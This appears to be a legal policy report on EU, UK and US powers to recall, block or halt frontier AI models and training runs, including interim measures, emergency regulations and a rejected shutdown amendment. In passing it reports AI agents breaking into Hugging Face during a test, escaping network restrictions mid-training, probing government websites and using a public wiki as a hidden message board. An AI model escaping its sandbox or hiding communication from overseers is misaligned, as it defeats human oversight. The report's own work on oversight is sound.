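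According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission's own procedural rules, which came into force on 10 August 2026, let it order interim measures against a general-purpose model while it investigates. The AI Act itself does not give the Commission this power.

Under Article 5(3) of those rules, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act. It must issue the order before it opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine.

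Interim measures are the fastest power the Commission has against a model, but their legal basis is uncertain. The AI Act allowed the Commission to write rules on two subjects: how to conduct evaluations and how to run proceedings that may end in a fine. A developer could argue that an order to take a model off the market belongs to neither. The rules' recitals do not explain where the power comes from. EU lawmakers knew how to grant this power, since they wrote it into the Digital Services Act and the EU's main competition regulation, but they left it out of the AI Act.

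The Commission has a good precedent in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, allowed it to take interim measures in competition cases although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The court reasoned that the Commission's power to end an infringement would be ineffective if the damage was complete before it reached a final decision. The same reasoning would fit Article 93 well, because a model that is helping criminals hack into hospitals could do most of its harm during a three-month evaluation.

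The penalty for disobeying an interim order is also uncertain. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but does not list failure to comply with an order under the procedural rules. The Commission could avoid this problem by citing both Article 93 and the procedural rules in its order. It could also fine the developer for the underlying breach.

A company may give way before the Commission uses its powers. In April 2024 the Commission threatened interim measures under the Digital Services Act against TikTok Lite, an app that paid users in France and Spain to watch videos. TikTok suspended the payments two days later. In August it promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently, and the Commission made the promise binding. But the payments were a minor part of TikTok's business, and an AI developer would probably fight harder for its main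 model.

### Hearings and court review

Article 94 gives a developer the same procedural rights that EU law gives makers of other products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to reply. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic would probably not have met these requirements.

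A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents the Commission relies on, though only its outside lawyers and experts can see some of the confidential material. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and longer if it takes investigative steps in the meantime.

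After the Commission notifies a developer of a measure, the developer has two months and ten days to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul it. The court would probably reject any argument by the Commission that a mere request cannot be challenged. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice held that a company can challenge any act that changes its legal position, whatever the act is called. A request that exposes a company to a fine seems to be such an act.

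The model would stay off the market during a lawsuit unless the court's president suspended the measure at the developer's request. To get a suspension, the developer would have to show that it has a serious case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh those of the public. Because money can make up for lost sales, they don't usually count as irreparable harm unless they threaten the company's survival. An American developer that earned most of its revenue outside Europe would struggle to show such a threat.

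In the main case, the court would usually defer to the Commission's technical judgment but check that its evidence was accurate and supported its conclusion. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) suggests how it might treat an uncertain danger. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it might make bacteria resistant to medicines that people need. The court upheld the ban, even though the evidence was incomplete and the EU's own scientific committee had not thought a ban necessary. It held that regulators did not have to wait for proof of harm but could not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

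If judges applied this approach to AI, a careful test showing that a model could plan attacks on power stations might be enough, even if no one had used it that way, but a general worry about powerful models would not. The developer would at least get a ruling on the evidence, which it could not expect in an American court under the Export Control Reform Act. Article 101 gives it even more protection against fines, because the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase them as it sees fit.

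### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers three weeks after getting them, when it sent companies requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates these requests to 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he is well placed to know. An article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received requests.

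The later date, Saturday 29 August, may come from a social media post. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published in The Star, says that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

It is also unclear whether the companies had to reply. Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under several EU laws, a company may ignore a "simple" request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. According to Mondaq, Article 75 of the AI Act now allows such requests for AI systems. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also called the letters simple requests for information, though he may only have meant that they made no accusations.

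The requests to providers of general-purpose models were binding under the Act, whatever their title. The European Commission's *Article 91* states that the provider "shall supply the information requested" and does not distinguish simple requests from any other kind. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. A company that had ignored a request because of the title the Commission gave it might still argue that it had not acted intentionally or negligently.

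According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety and security, including outside testing and how developers monitor a model once it is on the market. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or talked informally with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Regnier would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one, according to TecnoAndroid. In a later wire report on cash.ch, Virkkunen says a company should not put its own system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous.

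The Commission's tone hardened after new disclosures about OpenAI's agents. On 11 September Regnier told journalists that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that the agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report about it. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The timing matters because Article 55 requires a report without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks.

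Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies on 11 October. An information request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, and the Commission can close the matter without further action.

### How long it would take to stop a model already on sale

Suppose a developer released a model in the EU in spring 2026 and sells access to it over the internet. In December, criminals begin using it to break into hospital networks in Spain and Poland. The developer says a new filter will solve the problem, but the AI Office doubts it. The table separates the time limits in the rules from rough estimates of how long each step would take.

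| Step | Time limit in the rules | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports the attacks | "Without undue delay"; under the voluntary Code, two to 15 days depending on the harm | 2 to 7 days |
| Developer answers an information request | The Commission sets the date | 1 to 4 weeks |
| AI Office evaluates the model | The Commission sets the date for access | 1 to 3 months |
| Developer replies to a proposed restriction or recall | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | 2 to 4 weeks |
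| Commission orders interim measures instead | None | A few days to 2 weeks |
| Commission fines a developer that refuses | At least 21 days for a written reply | 1 to 2 years |
| General Court rules on a challenge | Developer must sue within two months and ten days | 1 to 3 months on suspension; 2 to 3 years on the main case |

If the Commission took every step in order, it would probably need two to five months to request a recall. Skipping the evaluation could shorten that to one or two months. With an interim order, it might get the model off the EU market within two weeks of learning about the attacks, but only if it was willing to use a power that no court has approved. By comparison, Commerce's June letter to Anthropic took effect the same day.

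The estimate of how long a fine would take is based on a case under the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened that case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined X two years later. The AI Office could be quicker, since a refusal to obey a recall is much easier to prove than a failure to moderate content properly. But Christoph thinks the office has fewer staff than its mandate calls for, and it has never handled such a case.

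Other European regulators can sometimes act faster. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there almost immediately and restored it four weeks later after making changes. The authority acted under the EU's privacy law, which would help in the hospital case only if the developer itself had mishandled personal data.

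A recall would also have limited reach. The Commission can take a model off the EU market, but the developer could still sell it in Brazil, where criminals could use it to attack hospitals in Spain. An EU measure would fully protect Spanish hospitals only if the developer chose to withdraw the model everywhere.

### Older models and published weights

Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance with the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The duties already apply to GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the cut-off, but not yet to the older GPT-4o.

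The Commission would have difficulty acting against an older model before August 2027. Interim measures seem to be ruled out because they require a prima facie finding of a breach, and the Commission could hardly find that the provider had broken duties that do not yet bind it. It might still try to request a recall under Article 93, which doesn't mention a breach, but the provider would have a strong argument that the Commission was enforcing the Act early.

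Most of today's frontier models are newer than the cut-off, but there may be a loophole. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds on a single large pretraining run as the same model. A developer could therefore claim the extra time for a version released in 2026 if it made that version by further training a model already on sale in early 2025.

Recalling a model is much harder once its weights are published, and this problem will not end in 2027. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but the European Commission states that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore ask a developer to recall a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer could delete the files from its own website and ask other sites to do the same, but it could not delete copies that people had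 already downloaded, inside or outside the EU.

The Commission can make requests under Article 93 only of providers, so it could not use that article to order the university to delete its copy. A website that hosts the weights may have to remove them under the Digital Services Act if they count as illegal content, but no court has decided whether a recalled model's weights do. National authorities could act against a company that sold a product built on the weights.

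The Commission could not fairly fine a developer for failing to recall published weights, because recalling them is impossible and Article 101 covers only intentional or negligent failures. It could fine the developer for publishing the weights without properly assessing the risk, since the developer should have known that publication was irreversible. The fine might deter the next developer, but people would still be running the model. To keep a dangerous model out of circulation, the Commission would need to learn of the danger and order interim measures before the developer uploaded the weights.

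## UK powers over AI companies, data centres and emergencies

No UK statute lets a minister or a regulator forbid the training or release of a frontier model because the model is dangerous. The UK left the EU before the AI Act became law, so a recall by the European Commission would not apply there. The nearest British powers cover takeovers, national emergencies, websites and exports. A cyber-security bill would add a few more, but the government has refused to include an emergency power to shut down AI systems.

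### The promised AI law

In July 2024 the new Labour government said in its first King's Speech, which lists planned laws, that it would seek a law to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) criticises the government for having produced neither a bill nor a consultation 20 months later. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, either.

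The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that the government would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but it can't oblige the government to introduce such a bill.

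Narayan responded to some of this pressure in a speech on 12 October. He told developers, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no power to enforce this. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

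The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which is before Parliament, would go much further. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September. It would prohibit developing, deploying or operating any AI system that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the authorities. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources someone could use to build such a system.

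The definition depends on what a system can do, so a developer might not know whether it was breaking the law until the training run had finished. The bill was due for its second reading, the first main debate, on 13 November. It has no government backing, and backbenchers' bills rarely become law without it.

### Blocking a takeover or a technology licence

The National Security and Investment Act 2021, which is in force, allows the government to block a transaction. A minister can "call in" a deal for examination when someone gains control of a company or an asset, or is about to, and the minister reasonably suspects that this may create a risk to national security.

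Acquiring more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes counts as gaining control, and a smaller stake can count if it brings real influence over the company's policy. In some sensitive fields, including parts of AI, the Act works as a licence requirement, because the buyer of a large enough stake has to get approval first and a purchase without approval is void.

The test for assets is easier to meet. Software, source code and algorithms count as assets under the Act, and a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, or to use it more than before.

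The government first used the Act to block a deal in July 2022. The University of Manchester had planned to license the designs of its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which could then have developed, made and sold products based on them. The sensors process images on the camera chip itself, which could help devices such as drones react very quickly. Kwasi Kwarteng, then the business secretary, prohibited the deal because he decided that the technology might help to build military capabilities that threatened the UK.

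In the same way, a minister could block a London AI developer from licensing a model's weights to a company with links to the Chinese army. But the Manchester order didn't stop the university from working on its sensors, using them or licensing them to somebody else. The Act controls who acquires a technology, and a developer that trains a model on its own machines and uses it in its own offices hasn't transferred the model to anyone.

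Because the Act defines control widely, a British engineering firm that pays for remote access to a model arguably acquires a right to use software, and the minister might be able to call in the contract. The Act can also cover assets held abroad if they are used to supply people in the UK. However, the security risk has to come from the deal. A minister could reasonably object to a customer that was a front for Russian intelligence, but would struggle to show that each of ten thousand ordinary business subscriptions was a threat. The Act also largely exempts people who buy something for personal use.

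The Act is also a poor fit for publishing weights, because the minister is supposed to give notice to the person acquiring the asset, and nobody knows in advance who will download a public file.

Once a minister calls in a deal, the review can take 30 working days, and the minister can add another 45. The minister can freeze the deal in the meantime with an interim order. Anyone who disobeys an order risks up to five years in prison, and a company faces a civil penalty of up to £10 million or 5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The company can ask for judicial review, but judges give ministers wide discretion on national security. In 2024 the High Court rejected a challenge from LetterOne, an investment firm that the government had ordered to sell a British broadband company.

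### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations in an emergency. The King makes them on ministers' advice, or a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can.

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or a war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. It lists the kinds of harm to human welfare that count, including loss of life, illness, damage to property, and disruption to health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy.

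Most disasters that people fear from AI would fit this list, whether a criminal or the model itself was responsible. Espionage might not, because it can damage national security without harming human welfare in any of the listed ways. If an AI agent secretly copied the Ministry of Defence's files, for example, the government would have to show that the theft was part of a war or terrorism.

The government must also meet several tests before it acts. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. New regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, and the need must be urgent. Existing law must be too slow or possibly too weak, or the government must be unable to find out in time whether it would work. Each measure must be appropriate and "in due proportion" to the problem it addresses.

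Suppose an AI agent running in a data centre in Slough is disabling ambulance dispatch systems across England. The government could make regulations the same day requiring the data centre to switch the agent off. The regulations would probably meet the proportionality test if they named the machines running the agent. Regulations closing the whole data centre would be harder to defend, because hospitals or other customers might depend on it.

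An operator that refused would face a light penalty, since the regulations can't create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. But the regulations can authorise officials to requisition property, so the government could take over the machines and turn them off itself. The American government can't do that under the Defense Production Act.

It would be much harder to use the Act before an attack. The government might argue that an emergency was "about to occur" if testers had watched a model in that data centre trying to break into the dispatch systems. If the testers had only found that the model was good at hacking, a court might well decide that no emergency was about to occur.

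Emergency regulations expire after 30 days at most, though the government can make new ones. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Courts can also quash them, for example if they breach human rights.

Governments have been reluctant to use Part 2, and apparently none ever has. Even in March 2020, when covid-19 was spreading quickly, ministers asked Parliament for a separate Coronavirus Act, which passed within a week. A court may therefore ask why Parliament couldn't deal with the AI problem too. In the Slough example, ministers could easily answer that people would be waiting for ambulances while MPs travelled to London.

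### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced this bill in November 2025 to update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Those rules require essential services, such as power and water companies, to protect the computers they rely on. The government's *Summary of the Bill* says that the rules cover physical dangers such as power cuts as well as hacking, and that twelve regulators enforce them.

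The bill would add data centres to the list, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would help supervise them. It covers centres with at least one megawatt of electrical capacity for computing, or ten megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. A data centre used for a frontier training run would easily exceed either figure. Narayan, who was defending the bill in committee, said smaller centres could still be covered in part if they supplied essential services, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

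These duties cover the safety of the data centre and do not extend to what its customers compute. An operator with good physical security, software and backup power could host the training of a very dangerous model without breaching these duties.

The power to give directions is more promising. ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* says that the minister could tell regulators and the organisations they oversee to "isolate high-risk systems that support essential services". On an ordinary reading, the minister could tell an electricity company to disconnect an AI agent from its control room. On a broader reading, the minister could tell a data centre to cut off a customer's model if it was attacking the electricity company. As introduced, the bill set a maximum penalty of £17 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover for disobeying such a direction, which a large operator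 would take seriously. But the power is for protecting essential services and their suppliers from a threat to national security, so the minister couldn't use it to keep a new model away from the public generally.

Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments to the bill in the House of Lords. It quotes Lord Holmes, a longtime campaigner for AI legislation, as saying that they would set up a regime for high-risk vendors and could require companies to get security clearance for technology contracts before signing them. Such a regime might stop an AI developer from supplying essential services, much as the Pentagon kept Anthropic out of defence work, but the developer could still sell to everyone else.

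On 19 October the government tabled a further amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that consultation and secondary legislation will follow.

Commentators disagree about how far this clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. If an energy company used a model, she writes, both the model and its developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier". Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the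 Commons science and technology committee, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

Smith may be right about foreign developers, since the details will depend on regulations that ministers haven't yet written. Even on her reading, the government would gain powers to inspect and test, and to sanction companies that didn't cooperate. A developer that handed over everything and reported problems with its own model could apparently keep selling it.

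MPs have since debated the Lords' changes, but the bill does not appear to have become law by early December. Some of its main provisions will need further regulations even after it becomes law.

### The rejected shutdown power

Sobel had tried to add an emergency shutdown power to the bill before he introduced his own. ControlAI helped him with the amendment, and eleven other MPs signed it, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members. The amendment would have let ministers write regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that the centre made available to many people in the UK or to essential services (UK Parliament, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026).

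The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious weakening of national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. As under the proposed American AI Kill Switch Act, an alarming test result alone would not have been enough.

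The minister would have had seven days to explain the order to Parliament, and a company could have asked the High Court to cancel it or award compensation. Data centres would also have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order and rehearse using it. This is a practical advantage over the Civil Contingencies Act, under which officials might find that nobody at a data centre knew which machines to switch off.

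Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that MPs grouped the amendment with others for debate on 16 June. But the Commons sent the bill to the Lords without it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version with Baroness Kidron. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

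UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the peers' version covered AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale" and placed duties on the companies that deployed them, as well as on data centres. On paper, it could therefore have applied to an American developer with many British users. It also set a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

Both versions made it an offence to fail to meet the requirements for equipment, communications, rehearsals and reviews, but not to ignore the shutdown order itself. The regulations would have had to deal with that separately. In some circumstances, though, ministers could have given officials the power to enter and turn the systems off.

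The government rejected the idea. A Mondaq article argues that a kill switch would work only with international agreement on when to use it. That is true of a model that runs in several countries, but it is a weaker objection to a power over data centres in Britain, because the government could physically reach them.

Kidron also proposed a "red lines" clause that would have required AISI to assess and approve certain AI products before anyone could make them available in the UK. A developer would have had to show that its product was not capable of, for example, resisting shutdown or substantially accelerating attacks on critical infrastructure. This is a very demanding test for any model that is good at finding software flaws. She tabled the clause in Grand Committee, where peers don't vote, so it needed the government's consent to pass at that stage. It does not appear to have entered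 the bill.

### Websites and exports

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can ask a court for an access restriction order, which requires internet providers, app stores and similar companies to stop people in the UK from reaching a service, including a foreign website. Ofcom can normally apply only if the operator has broken its duties under the Act and failed to put things right. It can seek an interim order sooner if the likely harm is too serious for it to wait.

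The Online Safety Act mainly covers services on which users share material with each other, search engines and pornography sites. It also covers some chatbots, such as those that search several websites. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real women and children. The following month ministers promised to apply the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

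This helps when a chatbot produces illegal images or encourages suicide. But a company doesn't breach the Online Safety Act just because its model is good at finding software flaws, and the Act has no rules on training or internal deployment. Ofcom would have to find a breach involving online content before it could ask for a block.

Under British export controls, officials can tell a company that it needs a licence to send an item abroad if the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to certain military uses in countries including China and Russia. This resembles an American "is informed" letter. The power could stop a British developer from sending model weights to a Chinese weapons laboratory. Deliberate evasion carries up to ten years in prison.

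UK export controls couldn't stop a developer from selling a model within the UK. British law also generally lacks the American concept of a "deemed export", so a foreign engineer in a London office can usually work on controlled technology without an export licence. The controls are weaker against open models because they largely exempt software already in the public domain. They also don't restrict models entering the UK from the United States.

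### A US-hosted model whose developer refuses to withdraw it

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI resumed testing American models after the Trump administration had blocked its access. Suppose AISI tests a model that an American company runs in Virginia and sells access to in Britain over the internet. The company has a small sales office in London but no British data centre. AISI finds that the model can break into the systems that banks use for card payments. The minister asks the company to withdraw the model from the UK, but the company refuses, saying its filters are good enough.

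At this stage the minister can't compel it. The investment law doesn't help because the risk doesn't come from anyone buying the company or acquiring its technology. Export controls don't apply because the model is coming into the country. Ofcom could act only if it found a breach of the rules on online content. The Information Commission, the data-protection regulator, could order the company to stop using people's data unlawfully, but the model's ability to hack banks isn't a data-protection offence.

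The government could still discourage use of the model by stopping its own departments from using it and publishing a warning. Financial regulators could press banks not to use it. If the Treasury had formally designated the developer as a critical supplier to the financial system, those regulators could also give the developer directions, and could bar it from serving banks if it broke their rules. These measures would do little about the main danger, which is that a thief could subscribe to the model.

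Two weeks later, criminals use the model to attack several banks. Card payments fail across the country, and some people can't buy food or fuel. This is a disruption to the supply of money, so the government can now use the Civil Contingencies Act. The government could require internet providers to block the model's website and app, and forbid payment companies from handling the developer's British subscriptions. Both measures could begin within hours. These companies have staff and equipment in the UK, so they would almost certainly obey.

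A customer could get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a computer in Leeds appear to be in Toronto. Many business customers might also reach the model through a large cloud provider, and blocking that provider's addresses could take hundreds of unrelated British websites offline. A British block, like an EU recall, also wouldn't affect criminals in another country, such as Romania.

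Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister have Ofcom suspend or restrict a communications network or service to protect public safety or national security. A developer whose business is answering questions probably doesn't count as a communications provider. Suspending an internet provider instead would cut its customers off from all other online services too.

Blocking the model would also hinder defenders, because banks might be using it to find and repair the flaws that the criminals were exploiting. ITPro reports that two government pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in official systems. Britain has few alternatives of its own and, as Smith points out, depends on American and Chinese models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases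 in the UK compared with the US.

The minister would therefore do better to ask Washington for help. American officials could pressure a company in Virginia, or BIS could send it a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic in June. Such a letter would also cut off criminals in Romania, but it might cut off the British banks too. In the Commons, Onwurah cited the loss of Fable 5 as an example of how a foreign government's decision could disrupt British plans.

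If Washington refused, the government could ask Parliament for a new law, which can pass very quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a one-day special sitting because ministers feared that British Steel's Chinese owner was about to let its blast furnaces in Scunthorpe go cold. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so an AI shutdown law would be much safer from legal challenge than an American president's emergency order.

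But the furnaces were in Lincolnshire, where officials could enter the site and keep them running. A new Act could make it a crime to serve British customers from Virginia, and the police could then arrest the company's managers if they came to London. American courts don't generally enforce other countries' criminal laws, so the model would stay on until the company or the American government switched it off.

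## Which powers reach a training run

OpenAI interrupted the training of its most capable models twice in the second half of 2026. The company made both decisions itself, with no public sign of an order from any authority. Most of the powers that governments have used against AI models apply only when someone outside the company uses, buys or receives the model. During a training run, the model may have no outside users, buyers or recipients, so these powers are much less likely to apply.

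### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI made this first pause because its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July, and because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Its largest planned run was still on hold at publication, while it trained at a smaller scale to check its safeguards.

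OpenAI's other research and its work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the slowdown as the company keeping its word, saying in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a report it had written. Each company could decide for itself because no law set a standard for either.

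The second pause began on 20 September, after an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped that run. It then "decided to pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). The public learned of this on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) names no agency that asked for the pause. President Trump publicly opposed slowing down, saying the country was not going to be "putting on brakes".

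OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce this until 23 October. By then it had used teams of its own agents to look for ways out of its research systems and repaired the flaws they found. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

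Under a government order, an official would have had to set the conditions for restarting and check that OpenAI had met them, and OpenAI could have challenged those conditions in court. No regulator had such an order to enforce, though if OpenAI had restarted on the second day with nothing repaired, California might have fined the company for breaking its own published safety framework.

### A refusal in Texas

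Suppose a US company is training a model from scratch in a cloud provider's Texas data centre. Some of its engineers are Indian and Chinese citizens on work visas. The company hasn't released the model, so it has no users in the EU or the UK. Halfway through the run, tests on a saved copy suggest that the finished model could take over the control systems of power stations. Officials ask the company to stop, and it refuses.

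| Power | Likely effect on the run |
|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, allocation order | Might stop it, if Congress renews the Act |
| "Is informed" letter from BIS | Could keep foreign engineers away from the weights |
| Texas's own AI law | Could stop it only if the company intends certain harms |
| California's SB 53, Defense Production Act surveys, FTC demands | Information only |
| Emergency economic powers (IEEPA) | Does not apply without a foreign threat and a foreign party |
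| Pentagon supply-chain exclusion | Does not apply, because the Pentagon isn't buying the model |
| EU AI Act | Probably does not apply to a new model |
| UK emergency, investment and online-safety laws | Do not apply |

The Defense Production Act is the best candidate, because the government can use it to direct how a data centre uses its machines even if no export, customer or foreign party is involved. But the government would have a weaker case in Texas than during an attack on water plants, because nothing has been damaged yet and officials couldn't say they needed the computing power for repairs. They would have to find other defence work for tens of thousands of chips, and the company would argue in court that this work was a pretext for stopping its model.

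BIS could use the deemed-export rule, as it did when the June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A letter could require a licence before the Indian and Chinese engineers received the half-trained weights. This might hurt the company badly if only those engineers understood the run. It would not make the training unlawful, because adjusting weights on a computer in Texas exports nothing if the weights stay in Texas. Staff who were citizens or permanent residents could continue the work. The company could perhaps keep the other engineers on the project by blocking their access to the weights, since BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

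Officials might argue that IEEPA covers the run because Chinese spies want to steal the weights. That threat would be foreign and probably real, but it would let the President block only dealings with the spies or the companies behind them, and the training is not a dealing with either. An engineer's job also doesn't give her a property interest in the model she works on.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, unusually covers development as well as deployment. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the aim of encouraging people to harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes, and prohibits a few other intentional abuses, such as unlawful discrimination. The state's attorney general can seek an injunction, but must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. A company that was building a general assistant,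 and found by accident that the model was good at attacking power stations, would not have the forbidden aim. Even if it did, the training run might finish within the 60 days.

Powers to require information would work better. Duties under California law begin with the training run, though the main reports come later. The President could also bring back President Biden's rule requiring companies to disclose their training runs. With that rule in place, officials would have known about the Texas run before the alarming test and could have started looking earlier for a way to stop it.

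### When the EU AI Act begins to apply

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so it can bind a company in Texas. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. Selling remote access to a single customer in the EU would be enough. Training a model in Texas does not by itself place it on the EU market, because the company has not yet supplied it to anyone.

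Two other provisions support this reading. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity from the Act before a model is placed on the market.

The duty to notify the Commission can arise once a provider learns that a model will cross the computing threshold. According to the Act's recitals, a developer can know this before training ends because it allocates computing power in advance. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should make this estimate before the large pretraining run starts. The Commission could therefore learn about a model months before anyone in Europe can use it.

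The guidelines also define a model's life cycle as starting with the large pretraining run. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data apply throughout that life cycle, including development. Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk, requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. These texts would make little sense if the Act applied only after release.

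One way to reconcile them is to look at who owes the duties. The duties fall on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A company that trains a model in order to sell it in Europe will become a provider, so it has to start assessing risk before launch day, while a company that never sells the model there does not become a provider of it. This reading is weak because it makes the duties depend on the company's plans, which the company can change. A developer could train a model for its own researchers, decide four months later to sell it in Germany, and claim that it had owed the Commission nothing until then.

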